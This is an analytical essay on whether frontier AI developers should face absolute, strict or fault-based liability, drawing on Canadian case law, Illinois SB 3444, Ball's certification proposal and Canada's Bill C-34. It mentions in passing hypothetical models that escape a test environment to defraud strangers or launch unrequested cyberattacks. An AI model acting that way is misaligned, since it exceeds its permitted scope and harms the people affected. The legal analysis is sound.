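# Absolute liability for frontier AI developers: should proof of reasonable care be a defence?

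## The three Canadian categories of offence and what they mean for civil liability

Absolute liability is legal responsibility that follows from proof of a prohibited act or event, however careful the person responsible was. The term comes from Canadian law, which has two other categories of offence. In one, the prosecution must prove a guilty mind (mens rea). In the other, which Canadians call strict liability, the accused can avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable care, a defence that absolute liability does not allow.

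The same question now divides proposals for regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A bill in Illinois would make a developer liable only if it acted intentionally or recklessly. A model bill from July 2026 would make the developer's care irrelevant. Canadian courts have debated this question for decades and have settled terms for it, but they developed those terms for punishment by the state, while most of the AI proposals concern compensation for people who suffer harm.

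### A city, a contractor and a creek

The three categories come from the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), a pollution case. In November 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company called Cherokee Disposal and Construction to dispose of all its refuse. Cherokee had to find the site and supply the labour and equipment. It chose land beside Cannon Creek with freshwater springs that fed the stream, dumped material over the springs, and piled garbage on top. The mound sloped steeply to within twenty feet of the creek and polluted the water.

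A court convicted Cherokee under the Ontario Water Resources Commission Act (later the Ontario Water Resources Act). The Crown (the prosecution) also charged the city. Section 32(1) made it an offence to discharge material that might impair the quality of water, or to cause or permit the discharge. A first conviction carried a fine of up to $5,000. A later one carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

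Five courts considered the charge. The trial judge acquitted the city because it had taken no part in the disposal work and Cherokee was an independent contractor. On the Crown's appeal, another judge retried the case, held that the Crown did not have to prove a guilty mind, and convicted the city. The Divisional Court quashed the conviction, mainly because it thought the charge combined several offences, and added that the Crown did have to prove a guilty mind. The Ontario Court of Appeal agreed that the Crown had to prove a guilty mind and ordered a new trial. One of its judges dissented because he thought the facts already found showed that the city must have known of the danger to the water and had failed to use its powers of control.

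The judges disagreed more about what the Crown had to prove than about the city's conduct, and they saw only two options. Under full mens rea, the Crown must prove that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly, knew the relevant facts, or was wilfully blind to them; carelessness is not enough. Under absolute liability, the Crown need only prove that the accused committed the act. In the mid-nineteenth century, English judges had created offences that required no guilty mind, to make petty police offences easier to prosecute, and English law had kept to these two options ever since.

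An earlier fisheries case, *R. v. Pierce Fisheries* (1971), shows the problems with requiring proof of knowledge and with convicting regardless of care. A company had more than 60,000 pounds of lobster on its premises, some of it below the legal size. The majority of the Supreme Court held that the Crown did not have to prove the company knew about the undersized lobster; one judge, Cartwright, would have required that proof. Roach, in *Absolute Liability Offences*, objects that Cartwright's view would require the Crown to show that the people directing the company knew what was in the crates, which might be impossible. Roach reads the majority's view as allowing a company to be convicted even if it had trained its staff properly and used the right equipment. Justice Brian Dickson, who wrote the *Sault Ste. Marie* judgment, read the case more narrowly, as holding that the Crown did not have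 to prove knowledge but not as ruling out a defence of reasonable care.

### The middle category

Dickson, writing for a unanimous court, adopted a "half-way house" that the High Court of Australia had already used. In *Proudman v. Dayman* (1941), a case about letting an unlicensed person drive, the Australian judge Owen Dixon had accepted that defendants could be excused if they honestly and reasonably believed the driver was licensed. Several Canadian courts had moved in the same direction, and Canada's Law Reform Commission had recommended in 1976 that every offence outside the Criminal Code should allow a defence of due diligence. Dickson drew on all of these to sort offences into three categories.

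For a mens rea offence, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt both the prohibited act and a state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The accused does not have to prove anything and must be acquitted if there is a reasonable doubt about either.

For a strict liability offence in the Canadian sense, the prosecution must prove only the act, again beyond a reasonable doubt. The accused can then avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care, or that it reasonably believed in facts which, if true, would have made the act innocent. The standard for this proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, so if the judge is unsure whether the accused took reasonable care, that defence fails.

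For an absolute liability offence, the prosecution must likewise prove the act beyond a reasonable doubt, but the accused cannot defend itself by showing that it was not at fault.

The reversed burden in the strict liability category was the new and contestable part. Dickson justified it on the ground that normally only the accused knows what it did to prevent the breach, especially when the accused is "a large and complex corporation". Critics attacked the judgment on other grounds. Strantz, in *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1992), records the complaints that it was judicial law-making and that it adopted an approach only a dissenting judge had favoured in the Ontario Court of Appeal. Dickson had anticipated the first complaint by pointing out that judges had also invented absolute liability.

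The city had never offered evidence of its diligence, because no court had told it that diligence mattered. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial.

### What the accused has to show

Under Dickson's test, a company must have established a proper system to prevent the offence and taken reasonable steps to make the system work. The defence depends on the care taken by the people who direct the company, so an employee's lapse does not by itself defeat it.

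Later courts spelled out what "reasonable" means. *The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence?* (Keen, Manhas and Bouhid, 2024) traces the lists of factors that judges use, the longest of which has fourteen. The factors include the gravity and foreseeability of the harm, the alternatives available, industry standards, the skill expected of the accused, the limits of the technology, and cost. Courts expect more care when the harm is greater and more likely, though in principle they do not require perfection.

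The defence still requires more than general good conduct. Ronda Vanderhoek, in a chapter of Ingelson's *Environment in the Courtroom*, describes a crab fisher who set traps too close to a closed area. The traps drifted over the line, and he contacted the fisheries department the next day. The trial judge acquitted him for his candour, but the appeal court reversed the acquittal because diligence must relate to the offence itself, and he contacted the department only afterwards. The defence also failed for an experienced lobster fisher, who had measured his catch with a gauge that nobody had checked against the department's own.

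Hazards that nobody has yet identified are the hard case, and the rulings on them differ. Keen and colleagues compare two from British Columbia. In 2000 the province's Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of Imperial Oil after refinery effluent containing a gasoline additive failed a toxicity test. The supplier had given no warning, no published research showed that the additive was dangerous to fish, and the company tested its effluent more often than its permit required. The majority held that a company of that size, with easy access to experts and to a simple test, should have known of the danger. A dissenting judge called this a standard of perfection. Two years later the same court acquitted MacMillan Bloedel over a leak from its underground fuel pipes, because the cause was a microbiological process that nobody could have foreseen. The court relied on mistake of fact, the other branch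 of the defence.

Keen and colleagues, who are lawyers acting for companies, conclude that judges increasingly reason from hindsight and that the defence is weakening. But one of their examples is the conviction of Syncrude, an oil sands operator, after about 1,600 birds died in its settling basin in 2008. Syncrude had cut both its bird deterrents and the staff who ran them, and had put the deterrents out late, so it is hard to call the company blameless. *Imperial Oil* is better evidence for their conclusion, and it is relevant to any technology whose dangers become known only through use.

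Ignorance of the law does not count as a mistake of fact, however reasonable it is. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *La Souveraine, Compagnie d'assurance générale v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2013), an insurer had written to Quebec's financial regulator to explain why it thought its conduct was lawful. The regulator did not reply, and more than six months later it issued 56 statements of offence. The majority upheld all 56 convictions. A mistake of law excuses only if an official induced it, and the majority did not treat silence as inducement.

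### The presumption, and how a legislature displaces it

Regulatory offences, which protect public welfare in matters such as pollution, food and traffic, are strict liability offences unless the legislature has indicated otherwise. Words such as "wilfully", "knowingly" or "with intent" make an offence one of mens rea. An offence is one of absolute liability only if the legislature has made clear that guilt follows from the act alone. Dickson told judges to decide whether it has by looking at the overall regulatory scheme, the subject matter, the importance of the penalty and the precision of the language.

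The clearest way for a legislature to create an absolute liability offence is to say so in the statute. Roach quotes a British Columbia statute that declared driving with a suspended licence to be an absolute liability offence, whether or not the driver knew of the suspension. Courts occasionally find absolute liability without such a declaration. After the province deleted this one, the Supreme Court still held, by five votes to four, that the offence was absolute. The suspension took effect automatically and without notice, so any mistake about it would be a mistake of law, and the majority concluded that a diligence defence would serve no purpose.

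Judges can also disagree about how to classify the same offence. In 1976 the Ontario Court of Appeal held that speeding was an absolute liability offence and restored the conviction of a driver whose speedometer had been faulty. In a later case where the driver also blamed his speedometer, the Quebec Court of Appeal classed speeding as a strict liability offence because it found nothing in Quebec's highway code to displace the presumption of strict liability. It added that anyone relying on an exception to the presumption must justify it.

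A Canadian statute that simply prohibited an AI developer from causing a certain harm, and punished violations with a fine, would therefore probably still let the developer defend itself by proving reasonable care. To remove that defence, the legislature would have to say so clearly, as Ontario did for wheels that come off trucks on the road. It would also have to be careful with prison terms, because combining absolute liability with imprisonment is open to challenge under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

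### Dickson's case for and against absolute liability

Dickson reported two main arguments for absolute liability. The first is that people who know no mistake will excuse them may take more precautions than they otherwise would. The second is that regulators bring huge numbers of small cases, and if they had to prove fault in each, the courts would clog and most violators would escape. Supporters added that the penalties were slight and that a conviction carried little stigma.

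He thought the arguments on the other side were stronger, especially the principle that the state should not punish people who have done nothing wrong. He also rejected the administrative argument. Judges already heard evidence of diligence when deciding the sentence, so they might as well hear it when deciding guilt, and Alberta and Manitoba had statutes that let a judge dismiss a traffic charge if the driver had not been negligent. Fines had once been $20 or $25, but by 1978 they could reach thousands of dollars, with prison possible for a second offence. Even a minor conviction meant lost time, legal fees and a damaged reputation for the accused.

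He said that "there is no evidence that a higher standard of care results from absolute liability." He suggested that someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has little reason to take more if care is no defence, and that conviction might only make that person cynical about the law.

Later Canadian writing relies heavily on this passage, but its argument is weaker than its reputation suggests. Dickson cited no study in either direction, so he identified a lack of evidence that absolute liability works, not evidence that it fails. His question also assumes that the accused is already doing everything reasonable. The incentive argument is at least as much about companies that fall somewhat short and expect to persuade a judge otherwise, and he did not discuss them. He also did not consider that a company might take an extra precaution to avoid the harm, and therefore the fine,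 even though the precaution would not help as a defence.

Keen and colleagues make a rival incentive argument for keeping the defence. They hold that a company that can escape conviction by documenting a sound safety system has a powerful reason to build one. Strantz reports that Canadian industry responded to the 1978 ruling with compliance programmes, environmental audits and risk assessments. This offers some support for the argument, but tightening regulation over the same years may also have prompted these measures, and documented diligence does not show that accidents fell.

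### What an accused can still contest

Even under absolute liability, the Crown must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the event happened and that the accused was responsible for it. Dickson's discussion of the city's position shows how much room for argument this leaves. He wrote that a party "causes" pollution by actively undertaking something that it is in a position to control and that results in pollution, and "permits" pollution by failing to prevent what it ought to have foreseen. A householder who pays for garbage collection has probably done neither if the collector dumps the load in a river. A large corporation that gives its industrial waste to a small local contractor with no experience of handling it is probably in an entirely different position. A city cannot shed responsibility by contracting the work out, because it can supervise its contractors through the contract or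 by-laws.

Depending on the verb used, the definition of the act can thus reintroduce foreseeability, and with it something close to fault. An offence of "permitting" a harm leaves more to argue about than an offence of "discharging" a substance. In a case about an AI model, the main dispute might well be over whether the developer, a business that had modified the model, or the user controlled the activity when the harm arose.

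Dickson took the need for control seriously, and quoted the English judge Patrick Devlin's warning that punishing a man for the act of someone he could not be expected to influence is pouncing on "the most convenient victim".

A few defences unrelated to diligence may also remain available under absolute liability. Keen and colleagues list three for strict liability offences. Officially induced error covers someone who broke the law on the authorities' own advice. The Supreme Court of Canada recognised this defence in *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), though the accused who raised it failed to establish it. Necessity requires imminent danger, no reasonable lawful alternative, and harm in proportion to the harm avoided. Impossibility covers someone who could not reasonably have complied. The Quebec Court of Appeal adds mental disorder. The Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal, which hears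 challenges to penalties under an absolute liability scheme, accepts that some defences remain, so Keen and colleagues seem to go too far in describing absolute liability as allowing none. Which defences remain depends on the statute.

### Penalties without a prosecution

That tribunal deals with administrative monetary penalties, which a regulator imposes without going to a criminal court. Absolute liability is most established in this area of Canadian law today. CART's *Defences an applicant can and cannot use*, a guide for people who contest a penalty, warns that "I did my best" and "I did not know" will both fail. Section 18(1) of the statute behind the scheme, which the Federal Court applied in a case about the transport of farm animals, expressly rules out due diligence and reasonable mistake of fact. The rule applies to small violations as well as large ones. The Federal Court of Appeal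 upheld a finding against a traveller who had brought stuffed peppers into the country, and held that the lack of intent was irrelevant.

Parliament removed the same two defences for environmental violations, in a section reproduced in OHS Insider's *AMPS and Due Diligence*. A government lawyer told members of Parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that the scheme is meant to be efficient and to spare both sides the time and expense of a prosecution. Dickson had found this administrative argument weak in 1978, but Parliament has accepted it for penalties.

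In 2009 the Federal Court of Appeal complained that the agricultural scheme combined the most punitive features of penal law with fewer defences and a lighter burden on the prosecutor. The Canada Agricultural Review Tribunal (CART) has quoted that passage in its decisions. Where a statute doesn't say whether due diligence is a defence, courts may allow it. In one ruling in the Federal Court Reports, the court allowed a due-diligence defence against a 6 per cent penalty for underpaid sales tax.

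### Compensation is a separate question

Fines and penalties go to the state, so a person who wants money for an injury normally has to sue, usually in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and so caused damage of a kind that the law recognises. The claimant bears the burden of proof throughout, on the balance of probabilities. Canadian strict liability also depends on reasonable care, but the accused has to prove that it was careful.

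A conviction does not by itself establish civil liability. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Saskatchewan Wheat Pool v. Canada* (1983), a grain company had delivered infested grain in breach of a federal statute, and the Canadian Wheat Board sued for its losses. The board relied on the breach alone, without pleading negligence, and lost. Dickson, again writing for the court, held that breaking a statute does not by itself create a right to damages, and he rejected the view that an unexcused breach automatically amounts to negligence. A breach may be evidence of negligence, and the statute may help to show what a reasonable defendant would have done.

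So if Canada made it an absolute liability offence for an AI developer to cause a certain harm, and did nothing more, the developer could be fined for an accident it had taken every care to prevent, while the people injured would still have to prove carelessness to be compensated. The legislature would have to create a separate right to compensation regardless of care, as Canadian statutes do in a few hazardous industries, up to a fixed limit. Dickson's objection of principle would lose some of its force against such a right, because he objected to punishing the innocent, and an order to pay for damage one has caused need not carry blame.

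### Why American "strict liability" is close to Canadian "absolute"

In American usage, strict liability means liability without fault, and reasonable care is no defence to it. Casebriefs' student summary, *Regina v. City of Sault Ste. Marie*, shows how easily the American and Canadian terms are confused. It describes Dickson as weighing the arguments for and against "strict liability", but in his own terms he was weighing absolute liability and creating strict liability as the alternative. Canadians have not always been consistent either. Strantz notes that some writers use the two terms interchangeably, and gives *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1860s English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, as an example of absolute liability. American and English textbooks treat the same case as the classic source of strict liability.

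| Rule | Purpose | What the claimant or prosecution must prove | What the defendant's care can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Compensation | Lack of reasonable care, causation and damage, on the balance of probabilities | Defeats the claim; the claimant has to disprove it |
| Strict liability (Canadian sense) | Punishment | The prohibited act, beyond a reasonable doubt | Acquits, if the accused proves it on the balance of probabilities |
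| US strict liability | Compensation | Causation and damage from an activity or product that the rule covers, on the balance of probabilities | Nothing |
| Absolute liability | Punishment | The prohibited act, beyond a reasonable doubt | No defence; may reduce the sentence |

When an American bill or article proposes strict liability for frontier AI developers, the developer would be liable even if its testing and safety procedures were excellent. Proof of that care would not be a defence, as it would be to a strict liability offence in Canada.

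The match is only rough. The American rule belongs to civil law, so the claimant has a lighter burden of proof than a prosecutor, and the money goes to the person harmed. American courts also commonly reduce or refuse damages when the claimant was partly to blame or knowingly accepted the risk. In claims over defective products, which some AI proposals take as their model, many American courts decide whether a design was defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so much of the argument about care returns as an argument about design.

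## The case for liability only when a developer is reckless or means harm

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in Illinois in February 2026, is the current AI proposal closest to Canada's mens rea offences. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for certain catastrophes unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness alone would not make it liable.

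SB 3444 resembles a mens rea offence in its test of the developer's state of mind, but its purpose is different. It creates no offence and no new right to sue. It would take away claims that ordinary law allows, so victims of a reckless developer would still need a claim under existing law, such as negligence. The bill does not define "recklessly" or settle which side would have to prove the developer's state of mind. Illinois's criminal code treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and a court might borrow that definition.

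### What SB 3444 covers

The protection applies to "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also have come through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) and Quartz (2026) listed the weapons as a separate kind of harm, which makes the bill look broader than it is. However large the damage, the bill would not apply if someone used a model to crash a power grid and directed the attack personally.

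The thresholds have an odd effect. If a model helped someone kill 50 people with nerve gas, the families could sue the developer for negligence. If 150 people died, they could not, provided the developer had met the bill's conditions. (The ARCH Act, the model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July, has similar thresholds.)

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or whose computing cost exceeds $100 million. To qualify for the protection, its developer must publish a safety and security protocol, comply with it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release. The protocol summarises how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would lead it to act, what mitigations it uses and whether outsiders assess them. It also covers the security of unreleased models and monitoring after release. The transparency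 report summarises the test results and what the developer did about the risks it found. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

The bill sets no minimum standard for the protocol. A developer with lax thresholds would qualify so long as it published them and kept to them. A developer could skip both documents for a model that it did not reasonably expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or by agreeing to let a US federal agency evaluate its models.

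### OpenAI's support and the law Illinois passed

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson said in April 2026 that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, but in May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection and had only been silent about it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which makes the protocol and the report conditions of the protection and would not oblige developers to publish anything without it.

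The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times. On 22 May it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page.

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed and the governor signed on 6 July. It makes publication mandatory for large frontier developers, requires an independent audit every year from 2028, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Legislators amended it to make clear that it creates no civil liability (WTTW News, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*), so victims must still rely on existing law.

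### Ball's proposal: certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) made a fuller case for protecting developers. He proposed that a government commission should license private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify it and audit it once a year. In exchange, the developer would gain protection from all tort claims (civil claims for wrongful harm, including negligence) that arise from other people's misuse of its models. It would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the body withdrew the protection for non-compliance.

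Ball anticipated that developers would choose the most lenient body. If a body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would give each developer a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

Ball's proposal is less generous to developers than SB 3444 in several ways. A claimant can usually prove gross negligence, which is very serious carelessness, without showing that anyone was aware of the risk. The proposal also protects developers only against liability for misuse by others, so a developer would still be liable if its model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding strangers. SB 3444 extends its protection to crimes that a model commits on its own. Ball also offers a softer version that protects developers only against smaller harms, for example those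 below $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, either the protection would end or a court would presume that the developer had been careful unless the claimant proved otherwise. SB 3444, by contrast, protects developers only when the harm is enormous.

### Why supporters want to limit liability

Ball's main argument is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the telephone. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, though a power company may have to pay if its badly maintained lines start a fire. He thinks negligence law would struggle to draw a similar line for AI, because negligence depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and almost any human misdeed is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines someone who discovers a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence and sells it, and asks whether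 the seller should be liable for everything the drinkers ever do.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a phone company does not help to write the fraudster's script. Tran (2026) points out in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that the developer's design and the user's input jointly produce a model's output, so it is hard to separate a design failure from a user's misconduct. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) among the tasks for which only the developer can take primary responsibility. If so, the developer has far more power to prevent misuse than an electricity supplier.

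Another argument is that open-ended liability deters useful products. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball notes that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers all benefited from liability waivers. These examples show that innovation has often come with waivers, but not that it needed them; cars have kept improving under product liability. His worry about who would pay is more specific to AI. Claimants tend to sue whoever has the most money, so if a small start-up's AI agent caused harm, they would probably sue the large company whose model it used. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese agent that had few safeguards and ran partly on Anthropic's model.

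Supporters also favor written duties that developers can read in advance over a jury's judgment after a disaster. Ball objects that judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first real safety standards for AI, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Few tort cases reach trial, and those that do can produce very different awards for similar injuries. By his figures, only about half the money paid out reaches the victims. A certificate would give a developer more certainty than a recklessness test, because under that test a jury might still have to decide whether the developer was reckless, with the company's internal emails in evidence.

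Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, is also concerned about expertise, but at the state level. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that it is too early to rely on tort law while norms are still forming and experts do not fully understand the technology. He adds that state attorneys general and courts may lack the knowledge to oversee complex models, and that independent auditors are scarce. Dozens of different state laws would burden small companies most, he argues, because large ones already have compliance teams. He wants Congress to set clear, uniform rules.

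Frazier does not propose a recklessness test, and he calls lawsuits such as the one against the chatbot company Character.AI over a 14-year-old's suicide "unquestionably warranted". He also warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safety, and that warning fits SB 3444 fairly well. Lyons (2025) likewise argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that special penalties for AI would deter its adoption and favour large firms, but he would apply the same general law to AI as to everything else, which would also rule out a special exemption.

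The White House supports part of this case. Its policy framework of March 2026, which Tran analyses, recommends that states not hold a developer liable when other people use its models unlawfully. Unlike Ball's proposal, the framework does not make this protection depend on certification.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, replied directly to Frazier in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025). He argues that disagreement about AI's dangers is a reason to use liability, because a regulator has to decide in advance how dangerous a model is, while a court can wait to see what harm it does. If governments lack expertise, it makes sense to give the companies that have it a financial reason to use it. He also thinks Frazier exaggerates the patchwork problem, since the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. Weil has the better argument on this point, because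 most of the burdens Frazier describes come from statutes that impose compliance duties, and protecting careless developers from negligence claims would not remove them.

### The careless developer

The main objection to a recklessness test is that it leaves out ordinary carelessness. Suppose a developer's protocol requires testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. The staff run the test but misread the results, and nobody checks their work. The developer releases the model, a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, and 200 people die. The developer was careless, but no one there knowingly took the risk. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe the families nothing if it had otherwise kept to its protocol. The terrorist would be liable but almost certainly unable to pay.

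*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, as saying that the bill sets the bar "very low". She said the law on highly dangerous activities typically does not consider the defendant's state of mind. Weil, also quoted there, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement. The people most at risk in such a disaster may never have used the model, so they cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer product.

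Supporters can reply that under Ball's scheme the developer must meet a heightened standard of care in return for its protection, and an auditor checks every year that it does. An auditor might catch the misread test before anyone died, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. Ball also doubts that the threat of lawsuits does much to prevent catastrophes. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that managers tend not to think about such extreme costs. If he is right, the recklessness test weakens deterrence less than its critics suppose.

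This answer is serious for Ball's scheme but poor for SB 3444, which lets the developer write its own protocol and requires no audit. It also deals only with prevention. Ball praises the US vaccine injury programme, which by his figures passes about 85% of its money to victims, but he does not propose a similar fund for AI. Under either plan, the families in the example would bear the loss themselves.

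Ball seems to have moved away from the exchange. His later draft of a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), has no such protection and describes the tort tradition of reasonable care as better suited to AI than static regulation or licensing.

### Proving a company's state of mind

A recklessness test also requires courts to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. In criminal cases, Canadian courts once used that of a "directing mind", usually a top executive. Parliament widened the rule in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners and the prosecutions collapsed.

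Section 22.2 of the Criminal Code now governs offences that require a guilty mind. It looks to the company's senior officers, who include anyone managing an important aspect of its activities. The company is guilty if a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit it, does one of three things:

- commits the offence while acting within their authority;
- has the required state of mind and directs other people in the company to carry out the prohibited act;
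- knows that someone in the company is committing the offence, or is about to, and fails to take all reasonable measures to stop them.

The guilty mind needed to convict a company has to be a person's, not a model's. Only the acts of its directors, partners, employees, members, agents and contractors can count against the company, and an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. If a model launched a cyberattack that nobody had asked for, the prosecutor would have to find a senior officer who had seen the danger and gone ahead anyway, which is roughly how the Supreme Court of Canada defined recklessness in *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985).

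There may be no such person, because developers often cannot predict what a model will do and knowledge in a large company is scattered. An engineer may have seen a worrying test result that never reached the executive who approved the release. The Code lets prosecutors combine the conduct of several employees for offences of negligence, but section 22.2 has no equivalent rule for combining what they knew.

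An Illinois court applying SB 3444 would use Illinois rules and the lighter civil burden of proof, but the claimant would face the same difficulty. The best evidence would be a specific warning that reached someone senior. General awareness of danger would be much less useful. Every developer that publishes a protocol on biological weapons has admitted knowing that the risk exists, so the bill would protect almost no developers if that knowledge were enough to prove recklessness.

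## The case for letting developers prove they took reasonable care

A rule of reasonable care excuses only developers that were careful, whereas a recklessness test also excuses careless ones. Canada's federal government has chosen a reasonable care rule each time it has drafted law on AI, first in a 2022 bill that lapsed and again in one now before Parliament. Both bills deal with money owed to the state. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School has defended a similar rule for compensation in detail. He thinks negligence suits AI better than liability without fault does, but he would make carelessness easier to prove.

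### Canada's chatbot bill

On 10 June 2026 the Canadian government introduced the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act. Most of it concerns social media, but the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) notes that it would also be among the first Canadian statutes to put safety duties directly on the operators of AI chatbots. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies these duties on the grounds that chatbots sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour or respond unsafely in sensitive situations, and that voluntary action by companies has not kept pace.

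The bill covers publicly available chatbots that hold human-like conversations and that someone could use to simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship or therapy. A general-purpose assistant probably qualifies, because a chatbot only has to be capable of this use. The duties would apply to services above a user threshold set by regulation, and the cabinet could add smaller services that pose a significant risk. The duties fall on whoever operates the chatbot, so they would bind a frontier developer that runs its own chatbot but not one that only supplies the model for another company's. They would not cover models that a developer uses internally.

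Operators would have to take adequate measures against the risk of the chatbot communicating harmful content, such as incitement to violence or material that encourages children to harm themselves. They would also need adequate measures against harmful behaviour, which includes posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating users into an attachment that may isolate them, and encouraging suicide or serious violence. If a user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill, the service would have to end the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Operators would also have to publish a safety plan that assesses the risks and how well their measures work.

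An operator's care matters at two stages. If its chatbot encourages a suicide, the operator breaks the law only if its measures against that risk were inadequate. Even then, section 100 lets it avoid a penalty by proving that it exercised due diligence to prevent the violation. This defence would probably matter most for the crisis rule, which requires measures that actually interrupt the conversation. If the interruption failed because of a fault that no reasonable testing would have found, the operator would be in breach but would have a defence.

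The maximum penalty for a violation is the greater of $10 million and 3% of the operator's gross global revenue, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Prosecution is for operators that disobey the orders of the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, break undertakings, or obstruct or mislead the commission. The maximum fine for these offences is the greater of $20 million and 5% of global revenue, and no one can be imprisoned for failing to pay. Section 109 allows the same due-diligence defence for these offences.

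Section 100 is the more revealing of the two defences. Section 109 mostly writes down existing law, since courts already presume a due-diligence defence to regulatory offences. Section 100 applies to administrative penalties, and there the drafters could have followed the agricultural and environmental schemes, which lack the defence, but did not. The reason may be that the older schemes impose far smaller penalties, while 3% of a large developer's revenue could exceed a billion dollars.

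The earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, was part of Bill C-27 of 2022 and would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output. Section 30 made a breach an offence, again with a defence for an accused who proved due diligence. A separate offence, which required a guilty mind, applied to anyone who made a system available knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about that, if the harm then happened. The bill's offences therefore fell into two of Canada's three categories, and none imposed absolute liability. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

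Bill C-34 is now before the House of Commons heritage committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained on 5 December, and the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. The main disputes are over a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech.

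The bill gives an injured chatbot user no right to damages.

### Benefits that developers do not capture

A developer earns revenue from its models but does not capture most of the benefits they may bring to other people, which economists call externalised benefits. If it must pay for all the harm, it may abandon uses that help far more than they hurt. This is Ramakrishnan's central argument against liability without fault in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

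One of his examples is a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year the answers prevent $50 million of harm from poisonings, cause $10 million of harm by helping a few users hurt themselves, and earn the developer $2 million. The public is much better off with the answers, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $8 million by giving them, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, it would owe nothing as long as answering was reasonable and it had sensible safeguards.

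Under a negligence rule, the people who are hurt, or their families, bear the $10 million loss for everyone else's benefit. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may sometimes have to refuse compensation so that a valuable activity can continue. Defenders of stricter liability, including Weil and the economist Steven Shavell, would rather make the developer pay and have the government subsidise the benefits.

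Ramakrishnan's reply is persuasive. A general subsidy would not change how the model handles the dosage question, because the developer could take the money and still train it to refuse. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular circumstances, and no legislature is likely to design one. Commercial pressure does discourage refusals, since customers dislike a model that refuses too much. His examples illustrate how a stricter rule would discourage valuable use, but they do not measure the size of the effect, which is an empirical question.

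He thinks the problem is worse for general-purpose models than for narrow ones. The maker of a self-driving car can list most of the ways it might hurt someone. A frontier developer cannot foresee everything people will do with its model, which also makes the risk hard to insure. If a model teaches a beginner to program, and the beginner later uses that skill to steal cryptocurrency, few people would blame the developer for having taught it.

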